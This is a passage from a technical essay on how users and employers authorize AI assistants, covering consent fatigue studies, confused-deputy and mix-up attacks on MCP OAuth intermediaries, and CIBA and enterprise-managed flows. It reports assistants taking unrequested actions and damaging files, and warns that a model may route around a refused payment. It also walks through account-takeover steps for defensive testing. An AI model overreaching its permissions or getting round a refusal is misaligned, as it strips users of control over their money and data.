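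*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code is in that file.

Coding prompts are harder to read than a request to send an invoice, so an experiment on everyday tasks is closer to Ana's situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions in a day of email, travel and bookings, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second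 group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

The number of prompts on a busier day follows from these results:

$$\text{prompts per day} = \text{actions per day} \times \frac{\text{prompts in the experiment}}{18}$$

The last two columns assume 180 actions, with the same mix of actions and the same time per prompt.

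| Approval policy | Prompts for 18 actions | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts for 180 actions | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 180 | 24 minutes |
| Model allows some and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 54% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 109 | 16 minutes |

Ana would see well over 50 prompts under all three policies. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. A real assistant would probably overreach less often than Yan's, so the second policy should produce fewer prompts in practice.

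The users' own rules blocked the least because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. That group then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Yan can't explain the difference, and it may partly reflect which actions people had chosen to be asked about. The later participants also all went into the third group, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three policies, so Ana couldn't judge how well a policy protects her by how much control she feels.

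Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome.

### More prompts, or fewer

One response to these results is to ask people at consequential steps and make each request easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, supports this approach. How closely the practitioners watched an agent varied with risk, trust, time and fatigue. They also wanted to know whether an action matched their intention and whether they could undo it. The opposing view is that fatigue has made prompts nearly worthless and that preset limits or an automated reviewer should replace them.

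The dispute depends partly on whether people pay attention again when prompts are rare. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read some requests, but people also reject plans they dislike, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, and fewer prompts won't help much if people can't tell what they are approving.

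Automated review did much better on those commands, but a dangerous command is easier to recognize than an unwanted one. A reviewer may recognize that deleting a database is dangerous but be unable to tell whether Ana wants to pay a new supplier. In the Ajar tests, auto mode was the most permissive of the five systems toward calls the task didn't need. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people then approved 46% of them. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

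Automated review also happens on the vendor's side, where invoices.example can't check it. Michael and Roesner object that users often can't see or control it either. They found that commercial agents tend to offer a choice between frequent prompts and an opaque reviewer. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time.

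Limits set in advance avoid both problems if they allow or forbid an action outright. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested action in that category and no necessary ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known how well "never" would work when they set the rule, and a single rule to allow or forbid all spending or all messages would have been too crude. Yan suggests building narrower rules from repeated decisions. For instance, after Ana has approved several reminders to one customer, the assistant could offer to send that customer future reminders without asking. For reversible actions, a short countdown with a cancel button could replace the prompt.

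The evidence supports prompting Ana rarely, and only for actions that she can't undo and that her limits don't already cover. Suppose that, of 180 actions in a day, 170 read or draft invoices, nine send invoices to existing customers, and one pays a new supplier. If Ana has set limits that cover the other 179, she gets one prompt, for the payment. invoices.example should show that prompt on its own page, with the new supplier's bank account and the amount clearly visible. Even with one prompt a day, Ana may still click through it, but she has a fair chance to notice if the account is wrong.

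### When the server may remember the answer

When the assistant sends Ana back to the authorization server, the server could skip the consent page and reuse her earlier answer. Parecki and Smith require the server to tie any stored decision to at least the client identifier and the resource. Ana's approval of assistant.example at `https://invoices.example/mcp` therefore doesn't cover the same assistant at `https://invoices.example/payroll`, or a different client connecting to the first address. The server also has to tie the decision to her account and the permissions she saw.

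The server should skip the consent page only if the client can prove its identity. Otherwise, an impostor that copies a desktop program's identifier could use the approval Ana gave that program, without her seeing anything. An MCP server that forwards logins to another company's service needs further precautions so that approval for one client doesn't carry over to another.

For changes after the first approval, a reasonable policy would be:

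| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New client identifier | Ask again, because OAuth treats it as a different client |
| Additional resource or wider permission | Ask again, with the addition marked |
| Redirect URI on a new domain | Ask again, because another party may now receive the codes |
| New name or logo | Review it, and ask again if Ana might no longer recognize the client |
| Signing now optional for a client that used to sign | Stop skipping the page |
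| New signing key and no other change | Don't ask, because careful vendors replace keys regularly |
| No use for several months | End the access, and ask if the assistant returns |

The last row follows a suggestion by Balash and colleagues, who also propose asking people to renew each approval about once a year. In their survey, about four in five people with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them, but after seeing the list, 95% of participants wanted a reminder at least once a year. Those with third-party apps had six on average, so yearly renewal would add about six prompts a year.

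## Keeping a consent tied to the client that asked for it

An authorization server can limit a remembered consent to one client only if it can identify the client making the request, and with many MCP servers it can't. Suppose invoices.example had an older authorization server that accepts only clients registered by hand, and the company didn't want to rebuild it for AI assistants. The company could instead put an MCP server in front of it, at mcp.invoices.example. The MCP server would act as the authorization server for Ana's assistant and as a single pre-registered client of invoices.example.

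Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, on research from 2025, explains why this design is common. The company tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 27 (4%) supported DCR. Anonymous registration invites spam and phishing, so most operators keep their login systems closed to unknown clients and let the MCP server handle them. Zhou and colleagues found that a much higher share of MCP servers supported DCR, probably because many of those servers are intermediaries that added it themselves. Of the 119 servers they tested, 81 passed users on to another service's login.

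A login through the intermediary works like this:

1. The company registers the intermediary with invoices.example by hand, under the identifier `mcp-proxy`. It does this once.
2. Ana's assistant sends her browser to the intermediary, with its own client identifier, redirect URI and PKCE challenge.
3. The intermediary stores these details under a new `state` value and redirects her to invoices.example, with `mcp-proxy` as the `client_id`.
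4. Ana logs in and approves `mcp-proxy`. invoices.example may remember her answer.
5. invoices.example sends a code to the intermediary, which exchanges it for an access token.
6. The intermediary sends a code of its own to the assistant's redirect URI. The assistant exchanges it for a token that works only at the intermediary.

Every login reaches invoices.example under the name `mcp-proxy`, whichever assistant started it. If invoices.example saves Ana's approval and skips the next consent page, a stranger's client can use her consent. This is a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with legitimate authority, here the intermediary, into using that authority for him.

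### No consent for each client

Suppose Ana connected her assistant last month. An attacker now registers a client with the intermediary, using a redirect URI on his own domain, and sends Ana a login link. When she clicks it, the intermediary forwards her browser to invoices.example, where she is still logged in. invoices.example recognizes `mcp-proxy` and skips the consent page. The intermediary then sends its own authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to Ana's account. PKCE doesn't stop him, because he started the login himself.

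The Model Context Protocol security guide lists four conditions for this attack: the intermediary uses one client identifier for everyone, clients can register themselves, the service stores consent in a cookie, and the intermediary doesn't ask the user to consent to each client. The last condition is the easiest for the operator to change, because the other three make the intermediary convenient.

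FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, met all four conditions when developers used it with Microsoft's login service, Entra ID. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes how a user who had once approved the MCP server would pass through the attacker's login without seeing a prompt. Version 2.13.0 fixed the flaw in October 2025.

Obsidian found a worse case at a company it doesn't name. The company had marked its own MCP server as a trusted client and switched consent off, so the attack also worked on people who had never approved anything. The intermediary had also put the client's redirect URI inside the `state` value without protecting it from changes, so an attacker could insert his own address without registering a client.

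To fix this, the intermediary shows Ana a consent page before sending her on to invoices.example. The MCP guide requires the page to show the client's name, the permissions and the redirect URI. The page must also not load inside another website, where an attacker could disguise the "Allow" button. The intermediary may store her answer, but only for that client. It typically can't identify her yet, because she logs in at invoices.example afterwards, so it may have to keep the answer in a cookie in her browser.

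The current Model Context Protocol specification requires this consent for each dynamically registered client. Operators should get it for clients that use CIMD too, because an attacker can publish a metadata file on his own domain about as easily as he can register, and either way the request reaches invoices.example under the name `mcp-proxy`. The consent page at invoices.example can't replace this step, even if it appears every time. FastMCP's *OAuth Proxy* documentation notes that such a page typically requests approval for the shared application without identifying the client behind it.

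### Consent from a different browser

The intermediary's consent page doesn't protect Ana if an attacker can approve the login in her place. He starts a login with his own client, clicks "Allow" in his own browser, and stops before the browser follows the redirect to invoices.example. He copies the redirect's address and sends it to Ana. When she opens it, her browser goes straight to invoices.example, which recognizes both her and `mcp-proxy` and returns a code to the intermediary. The intermediary looks up the `state` value, finds that someone approved this login, and sends its own code to the attacker.

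Ana is unlikely to notice the attack, because the link leads to the real login page of a service she uses. The intermediary could detect it, but it never checks whether the browser that returns is the one where someone clicked "Allow".

Obsidian demonstrated this attack on the MCP server of the payments company Square. The server showed users a consent page for each client, but an attacker could bypass it by sending the victim directly to Square's authorization server. If the victim had previously authorized the MCP server, the attack took a single click. With the resulting token, the attacker could see merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details.

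Square had already received a report of the problem and responded by restricting which redirect URIs a client could register, but it applied the restriction only to new registrations. Clients registered earlier kept their old redirect URIs, so the attack still worked with them. Square could have prevented this by checking stored clients against the new rule, or by also applying the rule at every login. Obsidian reports that the affected vendors fixed the flaws it had found in late September 2025.

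The intermediary has to tie the approval to a browser session. When Ana clicks "Allow", the intermediary sets a cookie in her browser that matches the `state` value and then redirects her. When a browser returns from invoices.example, the intermediary compares the cookie with the `state` value in the URL and refuses the login if they don't match. In the attack, the cookie is in the attacker's browser, so Ana's browser fails the check. Restricting redirect URIs is a useful extra defence, but it doesn't address the cause.

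The intermediary must set this cookie only after the user approves. If it sets the cookie when the consent page loads, a browser can pass the check even though nobody clicked "Allow". The MCP guide also requires each `state` value to work only once and expire after a short time, such as ten minutes.

FastMCP needed a separate fix for this flaw. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), an advisory from March, describes an attacker who approves his own client and then sends the remaining link to a victim. The reporter confirmed the attack only for logins through GitHub, but judging by the code, it would probably work with any login provider that can skip its consent page. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw five months after the first advisory and several months after Obsidian described the same attack. The advisory doesn't blame GitHub for skipping the page, since many providers do so for applications the user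 has already approved.

### Cookies set by another subdomain

The cookie check fails if the attacker can put his own cookie in Ana's browser. He approves his own client, keeps the cookie, plants it in her browser and sends her the link. The cookie and the `state` value then match because both come from his session. The intermediary doesn't know who Ana is, so the cookie is anonymous and the intermediary can't tell that it came from someone else's session.

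Browsers normally let a subdomain set cookies for its whole parent domain. If an attacker gains control of an abandoned subdomain, such as old-blog.invoices.example, he can set a cookie that Ana's browser also sends to mcp.invoices.example. He could do the same through a flaw that lets him run a script on any other subdomain.

Obsidian showed that the MCP server of the website builder Wix was open to this. The researchers simulated the takeover of a Wix subdomain by changing the address settings on their own computer, so the test shows what would happen after a takeover but not how likely one is.

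The fix is to start the cookie's name with `__Host-`. Browsers accept such a cookie only over HTTPS and only for the exact host that sets it, so old-blog.invoices.example can't set one for mcp.invoices.example. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* says the prefix is especially important for servers on its shared domain, workers.dev, where a neighbouring subdomain may belong to a stranger. The prefix doesn't help if the attacker can run code on mcp.invoices.example itself.

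A service can avoid all three failures by removing the intermediary and supporting CIMD in its own authorization server. Obsidian expects more services to do this, but it found that only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported CIMD. That count predates most of the vendors' announcements of support, so it is probably too low now.

### Why the intermediary must not pass tokens through

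In a simpler design, the intermediary would give the assistant the token it received from invoices.example. The assistant would attach this token to each request, and the intermediary would forward it. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and requires the intermediary to use a separate token for the service behind it.

With a passed-through token, the assistant could call invoices.example directly and avoid any limits or checks at the intermediary. The records would also be less reliable, because the intermediary may be unable to read the token and so unable to tell one client from another, and the logs at invoices.example may show the requests as coming from the wrong program. If the intermediary accepts any token without checking which service it was issued for, someone who steals a token from another service can use the intermediary to extract data.

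The company that Obsidian left unnamed also passed tokens through. Each token contained the user's name and access key, so an attacker who got one could bypass the MCP server and its tools and use the company's internal interface.

FastMCP avoids this by encrypting and storing the service's token and issuing its own token to the client. The client's token contains only a reference to the stored one, so it can't be used at the service. The disadvantage is that the intermediary holds a token for every user.

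A separate token is still a risk if it works at servers other than the one it was meant for. GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a third flaw in FastMCP. The library ignored the server address the client requested and instead issued every token for an address set in its own configuration, so a token meant for one MCP server could also work at another. Version 2.14.2 fixed this.

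### What the Fudan study measured

Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, published the broadest measurement of these servers in May 2026. They contacted 28,715 candidates found through two search engines that index machines on the internet, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys.

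Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that had become public by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and addresses.

For detailed tests, the researchers needed servers at which they could register a client automatically. They started with the 1,118 that advertised DCR and removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and servers that only a company's employees could use. This left 119, about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found. All 119 had at least one flaw:

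| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect URI | 114 |
| The server lets clients omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect URI | 72 |
| The server doesn't compare the redirect URI strictly with the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| The intermediary requires PKCE from the client but doesn't use it with the service behind it | 12 |
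| The intermediary trusts a redirect URI inside `state` that an attacker can change | 7 |
| The server accepts the same authorization code more than once | 6 |
| The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 |

The study reports a total of 325 flaws, but these counts add up to 335. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

A more important limit is that every server in the sample supported DCR, so the 96.6% with registration flaws doesn't describe MCP servers in general. It also doesn't mean that an attacker can take over an account at nearly all of these servers with one click, because the victim still has to approve the attacker's client if the server shows a proper consent page every time.

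The study also can't show how common Obsidian's three failures are, because Zhou and colleagues didn't count missing per-client consent, consent from a different browser and unsafe cookies as separate flaws. They also excluded seven servers that sent the browser back to the client without any action by the user, because they didn't consider this a complete OAuth login. An intermediary that skips consent could behave the same way, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most vulnerable servers.

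The flaw closest to Obsidian's findings is the unprotected redirect URI inside `state`. Of the 81 intermediaries in the sample, 40 put such information in `state`, and seven accepted a changed address. An intermediary can prevent this by keeping the redirect URI on its own server and sending only a random string in `state`.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that all 119 servers deal with clients that can't keep a secret. They count cloud-hosted agents among these clients, along with desktop and command-line programs. That classification is wrong for an assistant like Ana's, whose vendor can keep a private key on its own servers. FastMCP, for example, already lets clients with a metadata file sign with such a key. The researchers tested with VS Code Copilot, a desktop client, so their results show little about how the servers treat a hosted client that signs.

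Some of the flaws can be less serious for a hosted assistant than for a desktop program. If a server doesn't enforce PKCE, an attacker who steals a desktop program's authorization code may be able to redeem it. To redeem a hosted assistant's code, he would also need the assistant's private key if the server requires a signature. But neither PKCE nor a signature helps against the most common flaw in the table, because the attacker uses his own client and doesn't need to impersonate the assistant.

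### Mix-up attacks

The attacks described so far exploit an intermediary. A mix-up attack exploits the assistant, which deals with many authorization servers and can confuse the attacker's server with an honest one.

Suppose Ana adds a tool from tools.example without knowing it is malicious. The assistant sends her browser to the tool's authorization server to log in. That server immediately redirects her browser to invoices.example with the assistant's client identifier, redirect URI, `state` and PKCE challenge. CIMD makes this easy because the assistant uses the same identifier everywhere. invoices.example receives a correct request from assistant.example and may skip the consent page because Ana has approved this client before.

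The code goes to the assistant's genuine callback address. But the assistant treats the login as one at tools.example, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier there. The attacker can then redeem the code at invoices.example, unless the assistant must also send a signed statement. The assistant would address that statement to tools.example, so invoices.example would reject it.

The attack has been public for a decade. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, found it and three others while trying to prove that OAuth was secure in a detailed mathematical model of the web. After adding fixes to the model, they proved that OAuth met their definitions of security. The proof assumes that implementers follow OAuth's security recommendations, but many of the servers in the Fudan study don't follow them.

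The usual fix is to check the `iss` field. In the example, the assistant expects `https://tools.example` but receives `https://invoices.example`, so it stops before sending the code anywhere. The field is not signed. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* that it doesn't need to be, because an attacker who could change the response could already read the code inside it.

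The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol tells clients what to do in each case:

| Does the expected server's metadata advertise `iss`? | Does the response contain `iss`? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the expected issuer, and reject the response if they differ |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the expected issuer, and reject the response if they differ |
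| No | No | Continue |

In a mix-up attack, the expected server belongs to the attacker, who controls the answer in the first column and will choose "no". The assistant is still safe if invoices.example includes `iss` in its response, because the third row requires a comparison. If invoices.example doesn't send the field, the fourth row applies and the assistant hands over the code. So even a careful assistant can't use this check to protect users of a service that hasn't adopted it.

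An older defence works without the service's help: the client uses a different redirect URI for each authorization server and notices when a response arrives at the wrong one. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, rejects this for MCP because a CIMD file is static and can't list an address for every server the client might meet. With DCR it is possible but burdensome to operate. The reasoning is sound for an assistant that connects to arbitrary services, but it means the services have to act first, so they should start sending `iss` now.

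FastMCP's documentation describes a similar attack on intermediaries. A dishonest MCP server redirects Ana's browser to the honest intermediary, which skips the consent page because she has already approved her assistant. The browser check doesn't help, because Ana's own browser completes the whole login. By default, FastMCP now shows its consent page every time, so that Ana can notice that it names a different service from the one she wanted to connect. This is a weak last defence because people rarely read such pages. The `iss` check would be more reliable, but an intermediary can't detect whether a client performs it, so showing the page every time is still the safer default.

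More checks will probably follow. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft from July, extends OAuth's official security advice to threats that researchers have discovered since the earlier documents.

### Tests for intermediaries and assistants

An operator can run the following tests with its own accounts and two browsers. The first ten are for an intermediary such as mcp.invoices.example, though several also apply to an ordinary authorization server. The last three are for an assistant.

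| Test | Safe result |
|---|---|
| Approve one client, then connect a different one from the same browser | The intermediary shows a new consent page, with the second client's name and redirect URI |
| Click "Allow" in one browser, then continue the login in another | The intermediary refuses the login and issues no code |
| Open the consent page but don't approve it, then try to complete the login | The intermediary refuses the login |
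| Complete the same login twice, or wait until its `state` has expired | The intermediary refuses the later attempt |
| Try to set the session cookie from another subdomain | The browser rejects the cookie |
| Load the consent page inside another website | The page doesn't appear |
| Change the redirect URI, including any copy inside `state` | The intermediary shows an error and doesn't redirect the browser |
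| Repeat the redirect test with a client from before the latest rule change | The result is the same |
| Start a login without PKCE, or with the weak `plain` method | The intermediary refuses the request |
| Send the intermediary a token for another MCP server, then one for the service behind it | The intermediary rejects both with status code 401 |
| Return a response to the assistant with the wrong `iss` | The assistant stops and sends the code to nobody |
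| Leave out `iss` when the expected server advertises it | The assistant rejects the response |
| Return an error message with the wrong `iss` | The assistant neither acts on the message nor displays it |

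## Approval by an employer, or by a user who is not at the screen

An ordinary consent page is designed for a user who is at her browser and has the right to make the decision. But Ana may be asleep while a hosted assistant works for her, and an account she uses at work may belong to her employer.

### Asking on Ana's phone

Suppose the assistant goes through Ana's invoices at three in the morning and finds a bill for 120 euros from Nordpapier that is due the same day. It may read invoices and write drafts, but it has no permission to pay, and it can't redirect a browser that nobody is using. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), it can ask her on her phone instead. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define the steps. The assistant's server first contacts the authorization server directly, with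 a request like this (simplified):

```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example

scope=openid
authorization_details=(the payment, as structured data)
id_token_hint=(proof of Ana's earlier login)
binding_message=Nordpapier bill 1182
requested_expiry=21600
client_notification_token=(a random string)
client_assertion=(the assistant's signed proof of its own identity)
```

The request has to identify Ana in exactly one way. The assistant could give her email address, but here it sends an ID token that invoices.example issued to it earlier. An ID token is a signed statement about who logged in. CIBA has no payment fields, but it allows additional parameters, so the assistant can include a structured permission with a recipient and a limit.

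The authorization server authenticates the assistant, checks the request and immediately returns a request identifier (`auth_req_id`) and its expiry time. The server then sends a prompt to Ana's phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses.

When it registers, the assistant must choose one of three ways to receive the result. In poll mode, it repeatedly requests the result from the server, by default every five seconds. In ping mode, the server notifies a web address that belongs to the assistant, which then authenticates itself and collects the tokens. In push mode, the server sends the tokens straight to that address, so they would go to someone else if the address were wrong. Ping is the best choice for a hosted assistant, which already has a web address. If Ana takes six hours to answer, polling every five seconds requires 4,320 requests, while ping requires one notification and one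 token request.

### Which task the prompt belongs to

The `binding_message` is meant to help the user match the prompt to a task. Fernandez and colleagues intend it to appear on both devices, for example as a short code the user can compare. Their examples are a caller to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a payment terminal. All of them are taking part in the transaction and expect the prompt. Ana was asleep when the assistant sent its request, so she could not match a code such as `W4SCT` to a task.

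A description of the task is more useful. ConnectID (2026), an Australian profile of CIBA, makes the field mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose. But the client writes this text, and an attacker's client can also write "Nordpapier bill 1182". invoices.example should therefore take the recipient and the amount from the structured permission it will enforce, and mark the message as the client's own:

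```
invoices.example

assistant.example  wants to make one payment:
   Nordpapier, DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
   up to 120.00 EUR

Its note: "Nordpapier bill 1182"
Requested at 03:04. Expires at 09:04.

        [ Refuse ]        [ Allow once ]
```

Ana can also look for the task in the assistant's history. If it isn't there, the prompt probably came from someone else. An entry isn't proof, though, because a dishonest assistant could invent one.

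Unexpected prompts are a risk because the client starts the process. An attacker who has a client at invoices.example and knows Ana's email address might be able to send prompts to her phone at any hour. He could keep sending them until she taps "Allow" to make them stop, or send one when she is expecting a real one. CIBA has no redirect URI for the server to check and no browser session to compare, so her approval delivers a token to whichever client sent the request.

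As a defence, CIBA includes an optional user code, a secret similar to a PIN. The client has to ask Ana for it each time and must not store it, so a stranger can't start a request without her. The assistant can't use the code overnight, because Ana isn't there to type it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest exempting clients from the code if they don't identify users by a fixed identifier such as an email address. invoices.example could apply this by accepting overnight requests only with an ID token that it issued to the same client. A client Ana has never logged in through then can't prompt her. The server should also limit how many prompts a client can send, and let Ana block a client from within the prompt.

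### Refusal and silence

The authorization server's answers tell the assistant what has happened, but CIBA doesn't specify what an agent should then do about its task. A cautious policy would be:

| Answer | Meaning | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | Ana hasn't answered | Continue with work that needs no new permission |
| `slow_down` | The assistant is polling too often | Wait at least five seconds longer between requests |
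| `access_denied` | Ana refused | Drop the payment and tell her what remains unpaid |
| `expired_token` | The request ran out | Treat this as a refusal for now and list the bill for the morning |

After a refusal, the assistant shouldn't reword the request and try again, or pay the bill through another tool. Ordinary code should enforce this, because a language model may look for another way to finish the task. If a request gets no answer, CIBA allows a new one, but one reminder at an hour Ana has chosen is enough.

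The sample request in the standard expires after 120 seconds, which is long enough for a customer at a bank counter but not for a user who is asleep. The assistant can ask for a lifetime of six hours, though the server may choose a shorter one. Unless the matter is urgent, it would be better to prepare the payment as a draft and send the prompt at eight in the morning, when Ana is more likely to read it. If she approves hours after the request, the assistant should check that the bill is still unpaid.

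### How an employer gives permission

Suppose Ana works for studio.example, which owns the invoicing account. She logs in to both the assistant and invoices.example through the company's identity provider, login.studio.example, a service that handles staff logins for many applications. With ordinary OAuth, the identity provider handles her login to invoices.example but isn't notified when she then gives the assistant access. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes many such connections that companies effectively don't manage.

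The November 2025 revision of MCP added an extension for this, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It relies on a short-lived signed document, which Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, abbreviate to ID-JAG. The whole arrangement also has the name Cross App Access. It works like this:

1. Ana logs in to the assistant through login.studio.example, and the assistant receives an ID token.
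2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider, proves its own identity and asks for access to invoices.example.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this client and that company policy allows the access. It then signs an ID-JAG, possibly with fewer permissions than the assistant requested.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the authorization server at invoices.example and proves its identity again.
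5. The authorization server verifies the ID-JAG, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

For Ana, the body of the ID-JAG might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.studio.example",
  "sub": "U019488",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://invoices.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices.read drafts.write",
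  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3",
  "iat": 1796558400,
  "exp": 1796558700
}
```

The identity provider signs both the ID token and the ID-JAG, but only invoices.example can issue the access token. Company policy might allow bookkeepers to use assistant.example to read invoices and write drafts. Even then, invoices.example can grant less access than the ID-JAG lists, or refuse the request.

The authorization server must check that `aud` contains its own identifier and that `client_id` matches the client that just authenticated. A thief who copies the ID-JAG therefore also needs the assistant's credentials. The server must also check the issuer, because another company that uses invoices.example could have its own identity provider sign a document about ana@studio.example, and the signature would be valid. Anthropic's instructions for connecting services to Claude therefore require a separate list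 of trusted issuers for each customer. For studio.example, the list would contain only login.studio.example.

No consent page appears because the ID-JAG replaces the authorization code. The authorization server accepts the company's permission in place of Ana's, so it doesn't need to redirect her browser. The server already relied on the identity provider to establish who Ana is, and now also relies on it to decide what the assistant may do.

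Parecki and colleagues recommend this only for confidential clients, such as the hosted assistant. Public clients should send the user to an ordinary consent page.

They also advise the service not to issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the assistant can get a new ID-JAG from the identity provider, which checks the policy again. The user doesn't have to be present for this. Claude, for example, uses a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider to get new assertions. But the identity provider may require a fresh or stronger login, and then the assistant has to wait for Ana.

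### Approving a client by its address

A company can also exercise some control without ID-JAG. Parecki explains that an administrator can enter the address of a client's metadata file in the authorization server in advance. When Ana connects, the assistant presents `https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json`, and the server finds it on the company's list. The vendor doesn't have to change anything. With DCR this is nearly impossible, because the administrator has no identifier to enter beforehand.

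Such an approval covers only the client, so the server may still ask Ana which permissions to grant. A list of approved clients doesn't block others by itself. To keep studio.example's staff from connecting unknown assistants, invoices.example has to refuse every unlisted client for that company's accounts.

The fixed address also simplifies ID-JAG. The identity provider has to include in the document a `client_id` that invoices.example will recognize. Without a shared identifier, the provider needs a record of the identifier each service uses for the assistant, which is why Anthropic doesn't support DCR with enterprise-managed authorization.

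### Standards and adoption

CIBA has been a final standard since 2021. ID-JAG is still a draft of the OAuth working group, so its details may change. Revision 04, from May 2026, expired on 22 November. Drafts expire after six months without an update, so this doesn't mean the group has abandoned ID-JAG.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers declared the MCP extension stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code had added it on the client side, and seven services supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack was still working on it. In its documentation from the same month, Anthropic described its support as a beta with a waiting list, so "stable" referred to the specification more than to the products.

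In November, Okta began accepting staff and agent identities from other providers that support Cross App Access, including Ping, Descope and Oracle. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) gives the example of a company that buys another with a different identity provider. The acquired company's agents can then use applications behind the buyer's Okta system, and Okta records both the employee and the agent.

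Seven services is a small number compared with the thousands of live MCP servers, but they are common workplace tools, so the extension may already cover much of what an office needs. The extension is harder to adopt than CIMD because the identity provider, the client and the service's authorization server must all support it for it to work.

### Who decides, and who can take it back

| | Ordinary consent page | CIBA | Enterprise-managed authorization |
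|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ana | Ana | The company's administrator, within limits set by the service |
| When | When she connects the assistant or it needs more access | When the assistant asks, or hours later | In advance, with a policy check for each new ID-JAG |
| On what information | The client's hostname, the permissions and the return address | A short prompt on her phone, partly in the client's words | The client, the service, the permissions and Ana's role, but usually not the task |
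| Who can revoke | Ana or the service | Ana or the service | The administrator can stop new tokens, and the service can cancel existing ones |

The two methods can work together. The company's policy could let the assistant read invoices and write drafts, while invoices.example asks Ana on her phone to approve each payment. Ana can check whether the company owes Nordpapier 120 euros, which an administrator can't know in advance.

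Employers have a strong case for approving the connection itself. Without central control, each employee has to connect each service, and the security team doesn't know which assistants can read company data. Attackers have exploited tools that employees approved, such as the fake copies of Data Loader. An administrator can review a client once, and more carefully than hundreds of employees who are tired of consent pages. The extension also removes account selection, so employees can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Most of these arguments come from interested parties, though. Parecki works for Okta, which sells identity providers, and the maintainers' announcement contains testimonials but no measurements.

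The claim that a company can shut off access in one place needs some qualification. The administrator can stop new ID-JAGs immediately, but an access token works until it expires or the service cancels it. If the service doesn't intervene, the longest delay is

$$\text{longest delay} = \text{lifetime of the ID-JAG} + \text{lifetime of the access token}$$

because the assistant may exchange an ID-JAG just before it expires. In the examples from Parecki and colleagues, the lifetimes are 5 minutes and 24 hours, so a dismissed employee's assistant could read invoices for another day. Shorter lifetimes help. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a summary of a test with Amazon's agent platform, describes a system that uses five minutes for both. After an administrator removed a user's access, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and the existing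 tokens expired in under five minutes. The additional steps took about 0.6 seconds of a 30-second request.

The administrator also can't see connections that bypass the identity provider. A service can offer the extension alongside the ordinary flow. If invoices.example still offers Ana a consent page, she can connect another assistant without her employer knowing. The company sees every connection only if the service turns that page off for company accounts.

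Central control also makes the company dependent on its identity provider. If the provider fails, assistants lose access as their tokens expire. If an attacker gains administrative control of the provider, he may be able to authorize a client for every employee at every connected service without anyone seeing a consent prompt. Such an attacker could already log in as those employees, but an automated client could copy their data faster and with less risk of being noticed.

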